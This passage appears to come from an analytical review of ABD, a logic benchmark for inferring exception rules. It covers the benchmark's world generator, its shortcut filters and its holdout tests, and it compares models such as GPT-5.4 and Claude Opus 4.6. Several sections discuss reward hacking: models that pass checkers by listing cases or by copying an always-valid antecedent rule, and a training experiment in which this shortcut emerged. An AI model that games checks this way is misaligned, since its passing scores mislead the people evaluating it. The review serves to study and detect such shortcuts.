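Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes the passing ones more likely. Only models trained this way used shortcuts, as far as outsiders can tell about OpenAI's training. But two OLMo-3 models had this training and never used a shortcut, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, used 13 across the whole benchmark.

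Helff and colleagues found more direct evidence in a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing the check on renamed tasks. The first copy's scores on the two checks separated at around step 250, and by the end its ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher on a scale of 10. For the second copy, the difference stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one kind of task, but the runs differed only in the reward.

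Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random marking errors mostly slow training. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more harmful, because training reinforces the wrong behaviour. Accepting case listings could be an error of this kind, since a long formula that fits the training worlds passes every time.

### Why renaming does not expose case listing

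ABD already forbids object names in answers, so its answers can't be simple lists like those in SLR-Bench. The renaming test would not rule out any more answers, because any formula without names passes it. Renaming produces an isomorphic world, and a formula without names is true of corresponding objects in isomorphic worlds. If the objects a to e in the 33-node example become v to z, the formula still exempts the violator under its new name. The same is true of GPT-5.2's 370-node formula.

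Case listing in effect replaces names with descriptions that happen to fit only one object. Part of GPT-5.2's 539-node formula describes the only object that has Q and an R-arrow to itself but lacks P, and then tests whether x is that object. The equality sign makes this easy to write. None of the planted formulas in INDUCTION use equality, but 26.7 percent of GPT-5.2's answers to the main problems do, and those answers average 95 nodes. Removing equality from the language would not solve the problem, because a model can still express "y and z are different" as "some fact holds of one and not the other", as long as no two objects have exactly the same facts.

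To expose such formulas, a benchmark needs new worlds with a different structure, where the accidental descriptions no longer fit. The model must not see these worlds before it answers, or it can add another case for each. The five holdout worlds in ABD and the five new worlds in INDUCTION meet both conditions.

Better tests make the scores more accurate, but using them in training may not improve the models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, rewarding one group for passing a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and another for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 training steps the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. The untrained models also produced the wrong programs that passed the original tests, so training had probably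 not taught the models to exploit weak tests. In the train experiment, by contrast, the shortcut emerged during training.

### Limiting the size of the formula

Holdout worlds reveal case listing only after a formula has been written. A limit on formula size could exclude much of it from the start, because a list tends to grow with each added world, while a general rule stays the same length.

Counting formulas shows how much protection a limit on their size gives. INDUCTION's language has 14 symbols: four predicates, equality, "not", "and", "or", two quantifiers and four variables. If "and" and "or" each join two parts, there are at most 14ˢ formulas with s nodes, or about 10²³ formulas with 20 nodes. Ten worlds of ten objects have 100 labels, which allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. If the labels were random, the chance that any 20-node formula fitted them all would therefore be below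 one in ten million. At 30 nodes, the bound on the number of formulas exceeds the number of label combinations, so this argument no longer gives any guarantee.

ABD has less evidence per problem because violators are rare. Nine worlds of ten objects, with one violator per world, allow only 10⁹ arrangements. With P and R as the only allowed predicates, the language has 12 symbols, so the same guarantee holds only up to about eight nodes. This estimate is cautious because most sequences of symbols are not formulas and many formulas are equivalent. Still, a size limit that works in INDUCTION could admit many more coincidences in ABD.

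Some true rules are long, so a strict limit on length can reject the only correct answer. For example, English verbs normally form the past tense with "-ed", but no short formula describes all the exceptions. This is less of a problem in a generated benchmark, because the designer knows that the planted rule is an acceptable answer and can set the limit based on its size. INDUCTION, for instance, reports how many problems a model solves with formulas at most 25 nodes longer than the planted one.

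However, that margin is wide enough to admit the 33-node list above if the planted rule has 15 nodes. A smaller margin would exclude more lists, but also more legitimate answers that express a general rule clumsily or use a different rule from the planted one. In INDUCTION, success on new worlds declines steadily as formulas get longer, so no length separates rules from lists. Forbidding predicates makes the margin harder to choose, since a model may then need a long expression for what one forbidden symbol would have covered.

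Another option is to make size part of the score. Researchers in inductive logic programming, where programs learn logical rules from examples, have long done this. In the East-West Challenge, contestants looked for the smallest programs that could classify a set of trains. Turney, who took part, describes the contest in *Low Size-Complexity Inductive Logic Programming*. The effect of scoring size depends heavily on how the score combines it with errors. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) minimises errors first and uses size only to break ties. ABD's instructions also put exceptions before size, so a list with one fewer exception beats a rule a tenth as long.

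Adding size and errors together can reverse that ranking. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a score that adds the size of a rule to the number of examples it gets wrong. If we measure size in nodes and count exceptions instead of errors, the 33-node list in the two-world example would score 2 + 33 = 35 and the antecedent rule 6 + 8 = 14, where lower is better. The sum removes the incentive to list cases, but here it favours a rule that exempts everything the default applies to. The designer also has to decide how many nodes one exception is worth, because the logic doesn't determine this.

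Banning quantifiers from answers would be stricter still. According to *The Complexity of Definability by Open First-Order Formulas* (2019), a formula without quantifiers can separate two objects only if they differ in facts that involve no other object. With P and R, those facts are P(x) and R(x,x), so such formulas can distinguish at most four kinds of object. That leaves little room for listing objects one by one, but it also rules out any answer that depends on an object's neighbours, such as "x has an R-arrow to an object with P".

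A size limit also catches a shortcut only if the shortcut increases the quantity being limited. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access-control policies, using a checker that did not penalise irrelevant reasons. The models began to cite seven or eight features of a case, including ones that had not affected the decision, but their explanations were of ordinary length in words, so a word limit would have missed this. A limit on nodes works better against case listing, because each extra case adds nodes, but it cannot detect a short formula that fits a few worlds by chance.

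## Adding worlds and rejecting instances to defeat the remaining shortcuts

A short formula that fits three worlds by chance will often fail on a fourth. ABD's generator therefore adds worlds to each problem, or instance, to rule out a list of likely shortcuts, and it discards the problem if any of those shortcuts still works.

### How the generator builds a problem

The generator picks one of the seven default rules and pairs it with a planted rule. Batzoglou's templates for planted rules range from formulas without quantifiers to ones with several nested quantifiers. A template qualifies only if it uses the allowed predicates, and a limit on reuse keeps a few templates from dominating the benchmark.

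| Default rule | Predicates in the conclusion | Forbidden, besides Ab | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Q | Q | P, R, S |
| T2 | S, Q | S, Q | P, R |
| T3 | R, Q | R, Q | P, S |
| T4 | S, R, P | S | P, Q, R |
| T5 | S, Q | Q | P, R, S |
| T6 | R | R | P, Q, S |
| T7 | R, Q | Q | P, R, S |

Under T4, T5 and T7, the ban covers only part of the conclusion. A model still can't copy the negated conclusion, but under T5 and T7 it can write a weaker version. Every violator of T5 has an S-arrow to an object without Q. The model may not mention Q, but it may exempt all objects that satisfy the antecedent and have any S-arrow. That rule is valid in every world and never exempts more objects than the antecedent rule. The counterpart for T7 is P(x) ∧ ∃y R(x,y).

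Next, the generator samples worlds. It draws a density for each predicate from a fixed range and uses the solver to build a world with that many facts. A world W enters the problem only if the planted rule α* is valid on it and three further conditions hold:

- OptCost(W) ≥ 1, so the default needs at least one exception.
- cost(α*, W) ≤ OptCost(W) + 1, so the planted rule makes at most one needless exception.
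- OptCost(W) / |D(W)| ≤ 0.20, so exceptions stay rare.

These limits are tight when the facts are complete. A world of 9 objects must have exactly one violator, a larger world must have one or two, and the planted rule exempts at most three objects. The generator also checks the totals across all worlds and rejects problems that are too easy as a whole.

Requiring the planted rule to be valid creates the pattern a model has to find. In a random world, Q has nothing to do with R-arrows or P. Suppose T1 applies to five objects and the planted rule exempts two. The other three must then all have Q. If Q holds of each object with probability 0.4, only 0.4³, or about 6 percent, of random worlds meet that condition. Keeping only those worlds ties Q to the features in the planted rule.

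### Competitor elimination

Other formulas may fit the same worlds, so the generator then runs a loop:

1. It collects up to 30 competitors. These are simple formulas such as P(x) and ∃y R(x,y), shortcuts from earlier model outputs, and up to ten mutants of the planted rule, which are slightly altered copies. It drops any competitor that uses a forbidden predicate.
2. It tests the competitors on the current worlds. A competitor survives if it is valid on all of them and its total cost is less than the planted rule's plus a margin, typically 2.
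3. If any competitor survives, the generator looks for a new world that makes at least one survivor invalid or sufficiently more costly. Then it repeats the test.
4. It accepts the problem once no competitor survives. If some remain when the problem has reached its budget, typically 12 to 15 worlds, it rejects the problem.

Batzoglou compares this to counterexample-guided synthesis, a method of writing programs automatically in which each wrong candidate leads to a new test case that refutes it.

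The T2 problem from the first section, whose answers may use only P and R, can illustrate the loop. Suppose the planted rule, made up for this example, exempts x if x has R-arrows to at least one object with P and to at most one object without P. This rule passes all the filters on the three worlds below. The generator starts with W4 and later adds W3 and W5. The table lists the objects that each rule exempts.

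| Rule | W4 | W3 | W5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Violators* | a3 | a0 | a5, a7 |
| Planted rule | a3, a4 | a0, a5 | a5, a7, a8 |
| R(x,x) | a0, a8, a9 | a0, a8 | a8 |
| Antecedent and ¬P(x) | a3 | a3, a5 | a1, a5, a9 |
| Antecedent rule | a3, a4 | a0, a3, a5 | a1, a3, a5, a7, a8, a9 |

On W4 alone, R(x,x) is eliminated because it misses the violator. "Antecedent and ¬P(x)" remains with one exception, while the antecedent rule and the planted rule tie at two. The generator then adds W3, where "antecedent and ¬P(x)" fails because it misses a0. The antecedent rule now has 5 exceptions in total against the planted rule's 4, which is still within the margin. Adding W5 brings the totals to 11 and 7, which puts the antecedent rule outside the margin. No competitor remains, so the generator accepts the problem.

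No world can make the antecedent rule invalid, so only its cost can eliminate it, and a model can still give it as a valid answer. In one T2 problem with ten complete worlds, the antecedent rule costs 34 and the lower bound is 12. The planted rule may exceed the bound by at most one per world, so it costs at most 22. The antecedent rule is far above that limit but still repairs every world, so a reader who checks only validity would consider the problem solved.

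### Which shortcuts the ban handles

The ban rules out the standard competitor ¬Q(x) in some cases, and the loop handles it in the others. Under T1, T2, T3, T5 and T7, Q is a forbidden predicate, so a model that answered ¬Q(x) would fail anyway, and the generator drops it from the pool. Under T4 and T6, Q is allowed, so ¬Q(x) stays in the pool as an ordinary competitor that some world can defeat.

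The loop could never eliminate the violation formula, so the ban has to exclude it, along with other formulas built from the missing half of the default. The loop eliminates formulas in the allowed vocabulary if they fail in some world or exempt too many objects.

### The filter for "cheater" formulas

After the loop, the generator checks a second list, which Batzoglou calls the cheater pool. About 25 of its formulas are generic, such as R(x,x), "x has P", and formulas that are always true or always false. About 15 more are shortcuts that models produced in preliminary runs. They include ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)), which is the antecedent of T1, T2, T4 and T5. Another is P(x) ∧ ∃y R(x,y), the rule that is always valid under T7.

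The generator rejects the problem if the best cheater has at least one exception fewer than the planted rule:

Cost(best cheater) ≤ Cost(α*) − 1

This must apply only to valid cheaters, since the always-false formula costs nothing and would otherwise cause every problem to be rejected.

The filter's threshold is looser than the one in the elimination loop. A competitor has to be invalid or need about two more exceptions than the planted rule, whereas a cheater may tie with it. Batzoglou also describes the filter as rejecting problems in which a trivial pattern needs only as many exceptions as the planted rule, but under the stated inequality a tie passes. The loop already applies its stricter threshold to any cheater in the competitor pool, so the filter adds protection mainly against cheaters that did not make it into that pool of 30. The filter can also matter if the planted rule changes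 in an optional step, where the generator tries about 20 alternatives and keeps the best one.

### Shortcuts on neither list

Thirty competitors are few compared with INDUCTION's pool of about 1,500 or with the number of short formulas. Ten simple features in P and R, such as "x has P" or "some R-arrow reaches x", give 180 formulas when any two are joined with "and", each with or without "not". The generator tests only listed formulas, although a world it adds for another reason may also defeat an unlisted one.

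The formula "Antecedent and ¬P(x)" got through in a partially observed T2 problem with eight prompt worlds. Google's model Gemini 3 gave this formula, which was valid on all eight prompt worlds but failed on all five holdout worlds. Either the formula was not in the pool, or the loop had eliminated it on cost alone, which left it valid.

In one skeptical problem under T6, the filters missed a rival with far fewer exceptions than the planted rule. Batzoglou reports that nine models independently found a rule with 7 exceptions, while the planted rule had 21. The stated conditions should have excluded this problem. Each world needs at least one exception, so a valid rule with 7 exceptions implies at most seven worlds. The planted rule may exceed the lower bound by one per world, which allows it at most 7 + 7 = 14. Batzoglou attributes the case to a planted rule that allows too many exceptions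 when the hidden facts are unfavorable. Across all T6 problems, two thirds of the valid answers had fewer exceptions than the planted rule. Some of these answers may be better rules rather than shortcuts, but they show that the planted rule was a poor standard for judging rivals.

### How the holdout worlds are made

The generator makes five holdout worlds for each problem. It takes the range of world sizes, the predicate densities, the share of hidden facts and the range of costs from the prompt worlds, and samples new worlds with the same solver-based method. A new world must differ from every prompt world, the planted rule must be valid on it, and its cost and gap must fall within the range of the prompt worlds. The generator tries up to 150 times per world. It does not run competitor elimination or the cheater filter on these worlds.

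On average, the two sets look similar:

| Observation | Lower bound per world, prompt / holdout | Planted rule's cost per world, prompt / holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.27 / 1.33 | 1.78 / 1.88 |
| Partial | 1.20 / 1.32 | 1.68 / 1.75 |
| Skeptical | 1.36 / 1.54 | 2.05 / 2.10 |

The generator selects for this similarity, so it is weak evidence that the worlds are alike in other respects.

Batzoglou calls the holdout worlds "not an i.i.d. split" in the main text but "a pure i.i.d. distributional test" in an appendix. Here "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) means drawn separately from the same source. The two descriptions seem to conflict, but both are partly right. The holdout worlds are roughly independent draws from the worlds that suit the planted rule, while the prompt worlds are not, because the generator chose some of them to defeat particular competitors.

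A difference between prompt and holdout scores therefore has more than one cause. The holdout worlds are new to the model, which makes them harder for a rule that fits the prompt worlds by accident. But they are also easier to pass, because nobody selected them to defeat shortcuts and there are fewer of them. A rule that works on each new world with probability 0.9 has a 59 percent chance of passing five worlds and a 39 percent chance of passing nine. So a model can have a higher share of valid answers on holdout worlds than on prompt worlds, and a fall in that share does not measure overfitting alone.

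The holdout test also favours the planted rule, which covers every violator in the holdout worlds by construction. A model's rule is sure to be valid there if it exempts everything the planted rule exempts, but it may fail if it exempts less. The antecedent rule is always valid, so on new worlds, as on the original ones, only its cost can count against it.

### Does filtering create artefacts of its own?

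Selecting worlds to remove one regularity can introduce another that works as a new shortcut. A model trained on many problems of this kind could learn that P(x) and R(x,x) are never the best answer and rule them out without using the worlds.

Compiling the generator's list of shortcuts from earlier model outputs may also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models rely equally on shortcuts but prefer different ones. If the list comes from runs of only one model, the added worlds will defeat that model's preferred shortcuts but not the other's. The other model will then score higher without reasoning any better.

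One of the skeptical problems that Batzoglou prints shows that the worlds can be atypical. Four of its five prompt worlds, W1 to W4, are the same structure with different facts hidden. In W3, 22 of the 24 known S-arrows start from three of the ten objects, whereas about seven would if the arrows were placed at random. P holds of only two objects, although the stated range for skeptical worlds is 40 to 60 percent. These oddities probably arise because the solver returns any world that meets its constraints, whether or not it is typical.

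Near-copies of this kind weaken the elimination test. If a competitor makes one more exception than the planted rule in W3, and the hidden facts don't affect either rule, the competitor makes the same extra exception in W4. Together these meet the margin of two, though the evidence comes from one object in one structure. Five worlds like these also give a model much less information than five independent ones.

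A designer could avoid some of these problems by adding random worlds without selecting them against competitors. If a formula is unrelated to the planted rule and holds of 40 percent of objects, the chance that it covers one violator in each of nine worlds is 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003. Nine random worlds would therefore defeat most such formulas. Selection is more useful against mutants, which cover nearly the same objects as the planted rule. If only one world in twenty separates a mutant from the planted rule, defeating it takes twenty random worlds on average, but only one chosen world. To measure the side effects of elimination, a designer could build two sets of problems from the same planted rules, one with elimination and one without, and check whether models rank in the same order on both.

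## What the tested models did

Batzoglou ran eleven models on ABD between January and March 2026, so newer models may do better. Each model had one attempt per problem, with no solved examples from the benchmark (zero-shot). Models with a thinking mode had a budget of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Scores on the prompt and holdout worlds

Prompt validity is the share of problems in which the model's rule was valid on every prompt world. Holdout validity is the share in which it was valid on all five holdout worlds. The gap (in exceptions per world) and the size (in nodes) are averages over the answers that were valid on the prompt worlds.

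| Model | Developer | Prompt validity | Holdout validity | Gap | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 6.9 |

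The other five were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Nous Research's Hermes 4. Hermes 4 solved almost nothing, and the other four had holdout validity between 50 and 65 percent.

Most errors were in logic rather than syntax. Across all models, 21.7 percent of answers were well-formed formulas that failed on at least one prompt world, while 3.4 percent were not well-formed. If an answer lacked only closing brackets at the end, Batzoglou's marking program added them. The program did this for 6.7 percent of GPT-5.4's answers. Without these corrections, the model's prompt validity would have been about 80 percent.

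The scores for Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner seem to cover fewer than 600 problems. Batzoglou counts 512 valid answers for Grok 4.1 Fast, which is 95.2 percent of about 538 problems, and the same calculation gives about 566 problems for DeepSeek-Reasoner. At this sample size, the standard error of a holdout score is about two percentage points, so the order of these two models is uncertain, but their lead over Opus 4.6 is too large to be sampling error. Batzoglou advises treating the top four models as nearly tied on the holdout, which seems too cautious for a difference of 20 points.

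### Two kinds of failure on fresh worlds

A rule that was valid on the prompt worlds can do worse on fresh worlds in two ways. It may stay valid but exempt more objects than necessary, or it may miss a violator and become invalid. Batzoglou calls these parsimony inflation and validity brittleness. The table shows both by regime. The change in gap covers only answers valid on both sets of worlds.

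| Model | Holdout validity: full / partial / skeptical | Change in gap per world: full / partial / skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87% / 51% / 49% | +1.34 / +0.92 / +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% / 68% / 52% | +1.35 / +1.00 / +0.21 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 85% / 85% / 70% | +1.42 / +1.11 / +0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88% / 85% / 69% | +1.27 / +1.14 / −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 25% / 33% | +0.68 / +0.96 / +0.04 |
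| GPT-4o | 17% / 16% / 25% | +2.03 / +0.86 / +0.83 |

Under full observation, the first four models kept most of their validity but made about 1.3 more needless exceptions per world. In the skeptical regime, many rules failed, but the gap barely changed among those that stayed valid. Validity for Opus 4.6 fell from 99 percent on the prompt worlds to 49 percent on the holdout worlds.

Batzoglou groups the partial regime with the full one and treats a rising number of exceptions as the main problem in both. The figures only partly support this. Opus 4.6 lost almost as much validity in the partial regime as in the skeptical one. In an appendix, Batzoglou also counts about 600 answers in the partial regime that were valid on the prompt worlds but failed on a holdout world, compared with about 180 whose gap rose by more than two exceptions per world.

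Skeptical rules probably break more often because they must satisfy more conditions and the model has less evidence. In the skeptical problem that Batzoglou prints, each world has ten hidden facts and so 1,024 completions, and a rule must work in all of them. Skeptical problems also have fewer prompt worlds. Of the 571 skeptical rules that broke, 332 failed on at least three of the five holdout worlds, so most were not near misses.

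The small change in the skeptical gap may also be misleading. Batzoglou suggests that counting exceptions in the worst case discourages wasteful rules. But GPT-5.2's average gap was higher on the holdout worlds under six of the seven default rules and lower only under T5, where it fell from 2.4 to 1.3. These averages cover slightly different sets of answers, but they suggest that the drop under T5 offsets a rise under the other rules.

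### Why a higher gap need not mean overfitting

Batzoglou takes the rise in the gap as a sign that models fitted their rules to the prompt worlds, but one of the printed examples suggests another cause. In a partially observed T2 problem with eight prompt worlds, GPT-4o answered with the antecedent rule, ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)). A model can copy this rule from the default without looking at any world, so the rule cannot be overfitted.

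It exempted 22 objects in the eight prompt worlds (2.75 per world) and 23 in the five holdout worlds (4.6 per world). The gap on the prompt worlds was 1.5 per world. The gap on the holdout worlds was at least 2.6, because the generator's filters allow a lower bound of at most two exceptions in worlds of this size. The gap therefore grew by at least 1.1, about as much as it did for the stronger models in this regime. Here the increase can only come from a difference between the two sets of worlds. The generator matches them on the planted rule's cost and gap, but not on how many objects the default applies to.

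This is one problem, but the figures by formula size fit the same explanation. Under full observation, the gap rose by 1.3 to 1.9 exceptions per world for formulas with fewer than 15 nodes, depending on the model, and by 0.4 to 1.1 for those with 15 to 29. If overfitting were the main cause, the gap should have risen more for the longer formulas. Subtracting the antecedent rule's rise on each problem from the model's could separate the two causes.

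### Longer formulas fail more often

Batzoglou compared formulas of different lengths on the same 494 problems, leaving out exact copies of the planted rule. Among formulas no longer than the planted rule, 85 percent of those that were valid on the prompt worlds were also valid on the holdout worlds. Among longer formulas, only 28 percent were.

| Observation | No longer than the planted rule | Longer |
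|---|---|---|
| Full | 91% | 35% |
| Partial | 82% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 80% | 31% |

Both groups cover the same problems, so problem difficulty does not explain the difference. The antecedent rule might explain part of it, since it is valid on every world. It has 8 nodes under T1 to T5 and 2 under T6 and T7, so it almost always belongs to the shorter group. But if half the formulas in that group were antecedent rules, the other half would still need a 70 percent success rate to produce the average of 85 percent, well above the longer group's 28 percent. Long formulas also did much worse on new worlds in INDUCTION, Batzoglou's companion benchmark, which has no counterpart to the antecedent rule.

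### GPT-5.4: few exceptions, long formulas

GPT-5.4 had the lowest gap of any model and by far the longest formulas. The contrast was sharpest under full observation, where its valid answers averaged 106 nodes and a gap of 0.13. The median gap was zero, so at least half of these answers exempted exactly the violators. Across all regimes, 290 of its 511 valid answers made fewer exceptions than the planted rule, and these averaged 90 nodes. On one fully observed T1 problem, its rule exempted 12 objects, while the planted rule exempted 20.

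Only 28.5 percent of GPT-5.4's valid answers were also valid on the holdout worlds, compared with 63 percent for Opus 4.6 and 86 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The next table groups GPT-5.4's valid answers by size and gives the share of each group that remained valid on those worlds.

| Formula size | Full | Partial | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 nodes | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| 15 to 29 nodes | 77% | 32% | 26% |
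| 30 nodes or more | 15% | 9% | 16% |

GPT-5.4's rules therefore carried over to new worlds well when they were short and badly when they were long. Harder problems may explain some of the difference, because the model may have used long formulas where it found no short one. Together with the comparison on shared problems, the pattern is still good evidence of case listing. This remains an inference, because Batzoglou identifies case listing by length and failure on new worlds and does not classify the formulas one by one.

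The instructions may have encouraged this behaviour, since they prioritise few exceptions over a small formula. They also mention that the rule will be tested on held-out worlds, but not how much that counts. A fairer test of whether GPT-5.4 can find general rules would put a size limit in the instructions.

### How many answers were just the antecedent?

The antecedent rule needs only allowed predicates and is always valid, so a program that copied it into every answer would score 100 percent on both prompt and holdout validity, higher than any tested model. Only the gap would show that the program had just copied the rule. Batzoglou's results do not include this baseline.

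Two of the three answers that Batzoglou prints as examples of robust rules are the antecedent rule, including GPT-4o's answer above. Nine models gave valid answers to that problem, but only GPT-4o's remained valid on the holdout worlds. Those that failed included Gemini 3 Pro's "antecedent and ¬P(x)", described earlier, which made 17 exceptions in the prompt worlds instead of 22. Batzoglou writes that the simpler rule generalises because it avoids over-specification, but it also generalises because it holds in every possible world.

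The other example is Opus 4.6's answer to the ten-world T2 problem mentioned earlier, where the antecedent rule exempts 34 objects against a lower bound of 12. A competing answer exempted 30 but relied on the assumption that an abnormal object has an R-arrow to exactly one object with P, and it failed on three holdout worlds.

Batzoglou does not count how many answers were the antecedent rule. The published totals do set an upper limit. Since the antecedent rule is valid on both sets of worlds, a model cannot have given it more often than it gave answers that were valid on both:

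| Model | Answers valid on both sets of worlds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 455 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 417 |
| Opus 4.6 | 373 |
| GPT-5.4 | 145 |
| GPT-4o | 88 |

The true numbers are probably lower, but formula sizes suggest that some are substantial. In the partial regime, the antecedent rule always has 8 nodes. Valid answers there averaged 9.0 nodes for Grok 4.1 Fast, 9.4 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 15.9 for Opus 4.6. The first two models kept a holdout validity of 85 percent, while Opus 4.6 dropped to 51 percent. One explanation is that Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-Reasoner often answered with the antecedent or something close to it, while Opus 4.6 more often tried to find a narrower rule and got it wrong. If so, Opus 4.6 scored lower on holdout because it attempted more of the actual task. The gaps are consistent with this explanation, at 1.69 for Grok 4.1 Fast,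 1.54 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.02 for Opus 4.6.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o in the skeptical regime, where the instructions give P(x) as a sample answer. Under T6 and T7, P(x) is the antecedent rule, so copying the sample would always give a valid answer. GPT-4o's percentages work out to 28 valid answers on the 39 problems with those two defaults, and 19 on the other 123. Its valid answers in this regime averaged 4.7 nodes. If it had answered P(x) for all 28 and given the longer antecedent rule for the other 19, the average would have been 4.4.

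### What evidence of a real pattern looks like

The third printed example of a robust rule, the 18-node rule from Opus 4.6 introduced earlier, is more impressive. It answers a skeptical T1 problem based on where the R-arrows of objects with P lead. It made five exceptions in the five prompt worlds and five in the five holdout worlds, the fewest a valid rule could make on either set, since every world needs at least one.

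GPT-5.2 also made five exceptions in the prompt worlds of this problem. Its rule exempted objects whose only R-arrow led to an object with P, and it failed on one of the holdout worlds. The two answers had the same validity and gap on the prompt worlds, and their sizes differed by one node, so only the holdout worlds distinguished them.

Holdout validity and gap are therefore much more informative when read together for each answer than when averaged separately for each model. A model that gave the antecedent rule half the time and listed cases the other half could have respectable averages on both without finding any pattern. One could instead measure what share of the antecedent rule's needless exceptions an answer avoids on the holdout worlds, and give zero to answers that are not valid there. Opus 4.6's rule would then score 100 percent, while the antecedent rule and any case listings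 that failed on new worlds would score 0 percent.

### Breaches of the ban and the missing comparison

An answer that uses a forbidden predicate counts as invalid, but Batzoglou does not report how many answers did this. The published breakdown separates valid, invalid, unreadable and missing answers, so any breaches are probably among the invalid ones. About 770 answers were valid on none of the prompt worlds, which is unusual for an ordinary wrong guess. If nine worlds had one violator each, a formula that held of 40 percent of objects, regardless of which objects were violators, would miss all nine violators about 1 percent of the time. Some of these answers may be breaches that the marking program rejected, but very narrow formulas would also fail on every world. Batzoglou has released the models' answers and the code, so readers can count both breaches and antecedent rules.

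Batzoglou also reports no run without the ban, so the results cannot show how often models would have used the negated conclusion if allowed. They would have had a strong incentive to use it, since the violation formula is a perfect answer and some of the instructions contain an example of it.

Running the same problems with all four predicates allowed would fill this gap, but the change in scores alone would be hard to interpret. Under T2, for example, the ban removes both S and Q, which some legitimate exception rules need. A model could therefore do better without the ban because it copied the conclusion or because it had more predicates for describing a real pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether each answer is equivalent to the violation formula, which a solver can do on worlds of this size, and then testing whether the remaining answers still hold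 on fresh worlds.

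## The same restriction in other tasks that ask for an explanation

ABD's trivial answer is one case of a much older problem: every observation explains itself. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave abduction its logical form in three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. Nothing in this scheme stops A from being C, so "the lawn is wet" can explain why the lawn is wet. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) traces current work on abduction in language models back to Peirce's scheme.

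### Why restating the observation passes

Most formal definitions of abduction share Poole's two conditions. An explanation must be consistent with the background knowledge, and the two together must imply the observation. The observation itself always meets the second condition, and it meets the first unless the background rules it out. Given the background, every explanation implies the observation, so none assumes less than the observation does. Similarly, no valid rule in ABD exempts less than the violation formula, because every valid rule must exempt the violators and the violation formula exempts nothing else. In both settings, a preference for the answer that assumes or exempts the least therefore selects the one that restates what was to be explained.

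The usual remedy in logic is a list of abducibles, the statements or predicates that an explanation may use. Poole's definition includes such a list, the set of possible hypotheses, which is fixed in advance. In medical diagnosis, diseases would be abducible and symptoms would not, so "the patient has a fever" could not explain the fever. ABD's allowed predicates are the abducibles for an exception rule. Batzoglou cites Poole and a 1995 paper by Eiter and Gottlob as forerunners, and describes exceptions as what we infer when observations conflict with a default's predictions.

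### Allowing every assumption and charging for it

*Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming* (Schüller, 2018) does without the list and lets explanations use any predicate from the background rules or the observation. The observation then counts as an explanation of itself, so an explanation always exists, and the difficulty is finding the best one.

Schüller's main example is the text "Mary lost her father. She is depressed." Translated into logic, it becomes five statements: someone is called Mary, she lost a certain person, that person is her father, "she" is female, and "she" is depressed. Under the background rules, fathers are important to their children, pessimists are depressed, and when someone important to a person dies, that person has lost them and is depressed. The table compares three explanations. The last two also assume that "she" is Mary.

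| Explanation | What it assumes | Statements assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | all five statements | 5 |
| Mary is a pessimist | her name, who her father is, that she lost him, that she is a pessimist | 4 |
| Her father died | her name, who her father is, that he is dead | 3 |

Counting assumptions is enough to reject the restatement here, because one death explains both the loss and the depression. A second measure, coherence, counts the pairs of observations that have no common source in the explanation. All ten pairs lack a common source in the restatement, compared with six in the explanation that the father died.

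The third measure, weighted abduction, assigns a cost to assuming each observation and passes that cost back through the rules. Suppose an observation costs 100 to assume and a rule derives it from two conditions, each with a weight of 0.6. Assuming both conditions costs 60 + 60 = 120, so restating the observation costs less. Now suppose a second observation also costs 100 and has a rule of the same kind, and the two rules share a condition. Weighted abduction counts the shared condition only once, so assuming the three conditions costs 60 + 60 + 60 = 180, while restating both observations costs 200.

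The first two measures need several observations. If there is only one, restating it takes one assumption, and no other explanation can take fewer unless the background already implies the observation. There are also no pairs to count for coherence, so every explanation scores the same. In weighted abduction, another explanation can cost less than restating a single observation, but only if the weights are low enough. With two weights of 0.4 instead of 0.6, assuming both conditions would cost 80, less than the 100 for assuming the observation itself. In ABD, counting exceptions even favours the restatement.

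Schüller's example also shows that a ban can be too strict. Even the best explanation restates two of the five observations, because no rule leads to Mary's name or to the identity of her father. In the logical translation, "is dead" and "is depressed" share the predicate *is*. A ban on every predicate in the observations would therefore rule out the father's death and leave no explanation.

### Forbidding one statement or a whole predicate

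In *User Guided Abductive Proof Generation for Answer Set Programming Queries (Extended Version)*, Mahajan, Wong and Strecker (2022) work backwards from a query through the rules to collect everything that might help to prove it. A solver then picks the smallest set of assumptions that proves the query, and the user can forbid particular assumptions. In a proof about this method, they call a solution non-trivial if it is not allowed to assume any instance of the query's predicate.

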